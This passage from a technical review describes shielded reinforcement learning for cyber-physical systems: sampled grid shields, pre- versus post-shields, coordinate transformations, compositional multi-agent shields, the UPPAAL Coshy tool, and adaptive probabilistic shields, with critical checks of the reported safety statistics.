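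The sampling method also ran on three other systems, two of them from industry. The first is a variant of the cruise control example above, this time without an approximation designed by hand. The second is a converter that turns 10 volts into 15 and must stay within half a volt of the target. The third is a pump that must keep the oil in a tank between two limits while a machine draws on it. The group had already used Tiga to produce controllers for the pump, and David and colleagues report that these improved energy consumption by 60% over industrial practice at the time.

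| System | Cell size γ | Number of cells | Time with n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | 19 minutes |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 36 minutes |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 5 hours 23 minutes |

### How safe the sampled shield is

Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shield would be safe if step 3 found every cell that the ball can reach. But 16 sample points per cell can miss some of them. If the ball can reach a lost cell only from one corner of its current cell, and no sample point is close enough to that corner, the game treats the action as safe when it isn't. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach".

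They tested the shields instead. An agent chose its actions at random for a million episodes, and the shield corrected it whenever it chose a forbidden action. They found an unsafe run with a cell size of γ = 0.02 and n = 2, but none with the same cell size and n = 4 or more.

A test without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of N episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which drops to 1% when pN is about 4.6. The test therefore shows with 99% confidence that p is at most 4.6/N. For a million episodes, that makes the shield at least 99.9995% safe. The paper gives this figure for cruise control, the converter and the oil pump. For the ball it gives 99.9999%, which would take about 4.6 million episodes without a failure. Either the researchers ran more episodes than the million they describe, or the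 interval is too narrow.

An episode with the ball lasts two minutes. At 4.6 failures per million episodes, a machine that played continuously would drop the ball about once a year, which is acceptable in a game but not in a pacemaker.

The bound also holds only for an agent that behaves like the one in the test. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and would then seldom test the shield. The choice is sensible, but random behaviour is not the worst case. A gap in the shield does harm only if the agent reaches a particular corner of a particular cell and then takes an unsafe action. An agent that has learned to save money by delaying each hit until the last moment could reach such corners much more often than a random one.

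The authors give two reasons why the shields work in practice. First, more sample points make the approximation very accurate. They drew 100 million random states of the ball and checked whether the next state lay in a cell the method had recorded. With only three points per dimension, it did so more than 99% of the time. Second, the coarse cells add a safety margin, because an action has to be safe for every sampled point in a cell, even if the ball lands at the worst point in the next cell. If the sampling misses one cell, it has usually recorded a neighbour that is just as dangerous.

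The second reason probably matters more. Two minutes of play contain 1,200 decisions, so even an accuracy of 99.9% would mean about one unrecorded step per episode. Most of these steps must be harmless, or the test would have found many failures. The sampled shield for the ball also largely agrees with the one from JuliaReach, which is slightly more cautious.

The results for the converter are less reassuring. With γ = 0.05 and n = 2, the method produced a shield, and a million random episodes revealed no problems with it. With n = 3 and n = 4 at the same cell size, the method classified even the starting state as one from which the converter could not be kept safe. The shield with n = 2 existed only because the sampling had missed some transitions. Someone who had tried only n = 2 would not have known this from the test. With smaller cells, at γ = 0.02, all three values of n gave a shield.

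### Shields during learning and after it

Brorholt and colleagues also asked when to switch the shield on. A pre-shield is active while the agent learns, so it practises only with safe actions. A post-shield is added after learning and overrules the trained agent when necessary. For comparison, they trained agents without a shield and gave them a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. They repeated each training ten times and tested each resulting agent on 1,000 runs.

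Agents trained with low penalties had the lowest costs of all, but they broke the safety rule. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out.

Pre-shields gave better results than post-shields. In cruise control, where the cost is the total distance to the car in front, the agent with a pre-shield had a cost of 6,912 and the agent with a post-shield 11,371. When a post-shield steps in, several safe actions may be available, and the second agent chose among them at random. Choosing the lowest-cost action instead reduced its cost only to 10,768, and the shield stepped in 17.4 times per run instead of 13.5. The paper reports the same tendency for the converter, where the cost combines voltage error and the number of switches, and for the oil pump, where it is the volume of oil in the tank. It plots the costs for these two but doesn't list them.

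Their explanation is that an agent that learns without a shield builds its plans around actions the shield will later forbid. Similarly, a driver who has learned to follow closely and brake late does badly when someone else keeps braking for them. An agent with a pre-shield learns the best way to drive under the rules it will face.

In the 2020 paper from Graz and Aalborg, Bloem and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained agents to control platoons of 2 to 10 cars. Without a shield, the agent for ten cars crashed in 983 runs, apparently out of 1,000; with a shield, there were no crashes. (One passage gives 10,000 runs, but the average time before a crash fits only the smaller number.) For every size of platoon, the agent earned more if the shield was active only after training. With ten cars, for example, it earned 608 rather than 342. Bloem and colleagues wrote that they needed more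 experiments to understand this.

The two results may not conflict, because the shields worked differently during training. In 2023 the learner chose from a list of safe actions, whereas in 2020 it chose freely and the shield replaced any unsafe choice. Könighofer and colleagues warn that replacing actions can slow exploration and obscure which action earned the reward. In Graz, "post-shield" means any shield that replaces actions, even during training. Nobody has tested this explanation on the platoon, so the advantage of pre-shields is best established for learners that can take a list of allowed actions.

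A post-shield is sometimes the only option. Brorholt gives the examples of agents that come from another company and safety concerns that arise only after an expensive training run. In such cases the shield can still prevent most or all accidents, but it reduces performance.

Both kinds need the same table of cells, and the table's size is the main limit on the method. In cruise control, halving the cell size multiplied the number of cells by eight, from 190,000 to 1.5 million. Brorholt had already concluded in the thesis that memory use limits the technique to systems with few dimensions. At a hundred slices per dimension, a six-dimensional system would need a trillion cells.

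## Larger shields, unknown environments and use by other groups, 2024 to 2026

Each new state variable multiplies the number of cells in a shield. Between 2024 and 2026, Brorholt, Larsen, Schilling and several co-authors addressed this problem by changing the coordinates of the grid, giving each agent in a group its own small shield, and compressing finished shields for storage. Their latest paper deals with environments whose probabilities are not known in advance.

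### Coordinates that fit the motion

A grid needs very small cells if its lines cut across the system's motion. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give the example of a point that circles a round obstacle. A point that starts outside the obstacle stays outside. On a coarse square grid, however, every cell that touches the obstacle counts as unsafe. Each neighbouring cell contains some point whose path leads into an unsafe cell, so it counts as unsafe too, and this spreads until no safe cell is left.

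The solution is to describe the point by its angle and its distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so the point moves along one row of cells and never enters the rows that contain the obstacle. To find out where an action leads, the program converts a state t into the original coordinates, simulates the motion there and converts the result back:

next state = f(δ(f⁻¹(t), a)),

where f converts old coordinates into new ones, a is the action and δ is the original motion. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is safe in the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones.

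For the bouncing ball from the 2023 paper, they replaced the height p with the mechanical energy, which for a ball of 1 kilogram is 9.81p + v²/2. Energy changes only when the ball bounces or is hit. The second coordinate has to be the velocity v, because energy and height together do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. The number of cells fell from 520,000 to 650, and computing the shield took 1.3 seconds. They compare this with 19 minutes, but the 2023 paper gives that time for a grid of 3.6 million cells. At the same rate, 520,000 cells would take about three minutes, so the new shield is still roughly a hundred times faster to compute.

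Someone has to find suitable coordinates, and the gain depends on how well they fit. In a model of a satellite that must avoid several obstacles, using angle and distance as coordinates cut the number of cells from 176,400 to 27,300. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the researchers knew of no useful quantity that stays constant. They solved the game on a coarse grid for three steps, fitted a curve to the rough boundaries between safe and unsafe actions, and measured the pole's speed relative to that curve. This cut the number of cells from 900 to 400. All three models had two variables both before and after the change, so the method allows larger cells, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

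In these experiments, Stratego did at least as well under the transformed shield as under the original one in all three models, although a coarser shield could have made the learned controllers worse by forbidding too much.

### One shield for each agent

The growth is worst when several agents share an environment, since each adds its own variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) extended the cruise control example to a line of cars in which the front car may drive in any way. Each other car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

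A shield for a single car needs only those three variables. But no such shield exists for a car in the middle of the line, because the car behind might hit it. A collision stops both cars, and the damaged car can no longer control the gap in front of it.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each shield rely on what other shields guarantee, in a fixed order. Write φᵢ for the local requirement on agent i. Their proof rule is:

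If the shield of each agent i from 1 to n ensures φᵢ assuming φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ hold, then the n shields together ensure φ₁, …, φₙ.

The rule also requires that the shields always allow at least one combination of actions. The cars in the line are numbered from the back. Nothing drives behind car 1, so its shield needs no assumption. The shield of car 2 assumes that car 1 will not hit it, and so on up the line. The cars do not have to communicate on the road, because the shields already divide responsibility between them.

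The order prevents circular assumptions. Suppose two cars approach a crossing, and each car's shield lets it drive on under the assumption that the other car will stop. Each shield is correct if its assumption is true, but both assumptions are false, so the cars crash. In an ordered chain, the first shield's guarantee holds without any assumption. It makes the second shield's assumption true, so the second guarantee also holds, and so on to the last shield.

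Computing separate shields was much faster than computing a single joint shield. With three cars, the researchers stopped computing the joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. They then made the problem smaller by lowering the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres. The joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the researchers reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. The model has finitely many states, so the guarantee here is a proof about the model, unlike the statistical guarantee of the sampled shields.

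The same idea helped with learning. Because the shields rule out collisions from behind, what happens to a car depends only on the cars ahead, so the cars can learn one at a time from front to back. The sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds fell to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. A single learner that chose the actions of all nine cars at once did only slightly better than random. But each car minimizes only its own gap, so the result may not be the best for the whole line.

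The method has two limits. Training the agents one at a time works only if their dependencies are not circular, and a person has to choose the local requirements, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem of choosing these requirements. Its method searches through sets of local obligations that together imply the global requirement, and the agents then learn which set allows the best performance.

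### UPPAAL Coshy

The 2023 method required someone to write the sampling code for each model by hand. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, automated this step and built it into UPPAAL. The user states the safety property and lists the relevant variables, with a range and a number of slices for each. For the ball, the user asks for 1,300 slices of velocity and 550 of height. Coshy then computes the shield by sampling, as before, and passes it to Stratego. The time between the controller's decisions can now vary, and the model can call code written in C.

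This convenience comes with a weaker treatment of chance. The 2023 method covered random effects systematically, as if they were extra dimensions of the grid. Detecting every source of randomness in an arbitrary UPPAAL model proved too hard, so Coshy lets the simulator draw outcomes at random, and the user sets the number of draws per sample point. With nine points per cell and 20 draws at each, an outcome that has a 1% chance at every point has about a 16% chance of not appearing in any of the 180 draws. If that outcome is the dangerous one and the problem doesn't show up in a neighbouring cell, the shield allows an action it should block.

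The user can also make a shield unsafe by leaving out a variable, because Coshy fixes every omitted variable at its initial value. Omitting a counter that only adds up costs is harmless. But if the user left out the speed of the car in front in the cruise control example, Coshy would compute the shield as if that car never changed speed.

A finished shield is a long table, and neighbouring cells often allow the same actions. The CAAP algorithm (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings) merges such cells. It starts from one cell and extends it step by step into a larger rectangle. An extension is valid if all cells inside allow the same actions, the rectangle does not overlap a finished one, and what remains of any region it cuts into is still a rectangle. The program stores the result as a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the velocity below 3?" that ends in a list of allowed actions.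 The tree allows exactly the same actions as the table.

| Model | Cells | Time to compute shield | Regions after CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 seconds | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 seconds | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 seconds | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 seconds | 24 |

CAAP makes it easier to put a shield on a small device, but it needs the full table first, so it does not make it possible to compute shields for larger systems. In the 2025 version it was still a separate program, so the user had to save the shield to a file, run CAAP and load the result back into UPPAAL. A change of coordinates does reduce the computation. With energy in place of height, Coshy produced a 1,300-cell shield for the ball in 5 seconds, and CAAP then reduced it to 79 regions.

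The researchers tested each of the four shields in 10,000 runs and found no unsafe runs. They report that the shields are at least 99.47% safe with 99% confidence. This looks like a misprint for 99.947%, because their interval for the ball's failure rate runs from 0 to 0.00053. Even with the higher figure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about a hundred times that of the 2023 tests, which used a million episodes.

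### When nobody knows the probabilities

A shield that forbids every action with any chance of disaster may leave an agent with no permitted actions. A probabilistic shield instead allows actions whose risk stays below a limit, but computing one normally requires the exact transition probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume only that the possible transitions are known. Maris Galesloot works at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and another co-author, Nils Jansen, works at Bochum and Radboud.

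While the agent learns, the program counts how often each action leads to each state and turns the counts into intervals for the probabilities. Suppose an action has ended in an unsafe state in 37 of 185 attempts. The inequality that gave UPPAAL SMC its number of runs puts the true risk between 10% and 30% with 95% confidence. If the limit is 20%, a cautious shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. After every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the intervals and computes a new shield with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

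By default, the researchers estimate intervals with a different method, which needs less data but gives no guarantee after a finite number of observations. They also tested intervals with such a guarantee, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

A cautious shield can also prevent its own improvement. If it blocks an action because there is little data on it, the agent never tries the action and so never collects more data. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent ignore the shield when it explores. In 5% of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. These unprotected steps are a serious drawback if training takes place on a real machine.

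The researchers ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. In most of them, agents with an adaptive shield broke the safety rule during training about as often as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, even though they received a penalty for each violation.

After training, the default cautious shield, with a limit of 5%, kept the share of unsafe episodes between 0% and 4.4% in four environments. In one of these, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one. Without a shield, it learned to take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. In another, the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, and 99.2% of episodes were unsafe without a shield, compared with 4.0% with the adaptive shield. But the agent's average reward with the adaptive shield was 8.27, compared with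 19.86 under a shield that used the true probabilities and had a similar failure rate.

In the fifth environment, where an aircraft must avoid another, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, which is above the limit. The authors attribute this to the agent finding an imperfect route early. As the agent gathers data on this route, the intervals there shrink and the route looks safer than alternatives the agent has hardly tried. The cautious shield then keeps the agent on this route, even if a safer one exists.

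### Risk that adds up

The adaptive shield also does not count risk the agent has already taken. In each state it checks only whether the agent can still stay below the limit from there on. Ten steps that each carry a 1% risk have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, but a shield with a limit of 5% can allow all of them if a safe way to continue exists after each. Könighofer and colleagues defend this design in their review, arguing that a shield that counts past risk tends to be too strict and hard to compute, and that it restricts the agent because of dangers it has already escaped.

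In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that a shield that keeps the total risk within a limit must sometimes interfere with strategies that already stay within that limit. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. In each room it can leave safely or take a step that is certain to end in disaster, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal step in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always fails. The shield can observe only the room that the agent enters, not what it would have done in the other. To stop the agent that always fails, the shield has to block the fatal step in at least one room, and it then also interferes with an agent that takes the step only in that room.

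Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that take the agent's whole path into account. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a record of the agent's choices and add each one if even the most dangerous strategy the larger shield would allow stays within the risk limit. In one test, a delivery drone without a shield crashed with a probability of 91%. With a limit of 5%, the new shield reduced this to 5.0% and allowed 25.6% of the drone's choices, compared with 16.0% for a shield that allowed only the safest actions. With a limit of 20%, it allowed 74.3%.

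They also tested a shield that ignores the past and compares each action with the safest one available. In a power management task, it blocked no actions and left a risk of 47.9% when the limit was 1%. Brorholt and colleagues use a different rule with the same weakness.

Heck and colleagues' method needs the exact probabilities, while the adaptive shield learns them but gives no guarantee about the total risk. The two approaches might be combined. Brorholt and colleagues write that their procedure could use other kinds of shield, and Heck and colleagues write that theirs could work with a learned model if the model's accuracy were formally guaranteed.

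### Citation, collaboration and reuse

Researchers elsewhere cite the Aalborg shields but show little sign of using them. Könighofer and colleagues mention *Uppaal Stratego* and the 2023 sampling paper in one clause each, in a passage on continuous systems. They computed the shields for their own demonstrations with Tempest, a tool from Graz. Heck and colleagues cite the multi-agent paper as an example of work on a different problem, and their software relies on the model checker Storm. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has the most detailed discussion of an Aalborg method, the ordered proof rule, but uses a different kind of proof.

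In one case, the Aalborg group adopted a method from outside. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, computed shields for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. On their largest test, a version of Pacman, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one. They cite three Aalborg papers as extensions of shielding to hybrid and multi-agent systems, but they used Storm and a method of their own. Brorholt and colleagues then used that method for the adaptive shield, with Galesloot and Jansen as co-authors. The joint paper is evidence that the two groups work together, but not that other groups have adopted Aalborg's tools.

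These papers also come from a small circle of researchers. Jansen is an author of the review, the offline-learning paper and the adaptive-shield paper, and Sebastian Junges of Radboud is an author of the review and the paper by Heck and colleagues. Publications are an incomplete measure of use, though, because engineers who use UPPAAL Coshy may never write about it, and the tool dates only from 2025.

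Brorholt's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-physical Systems*, collects papers on shields for hybrid systems, for several agents and for unknown environments. Brorholt offers it as a preprint on *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt* and names Larsen and Schilling as supervisors. The site still lists Brorholt as a "PhD student", so the university may not yet have awarded the degree. None of the five research papers listed there is about language models or other AI systems used for anything besides controlling physical processes or simulations of them.
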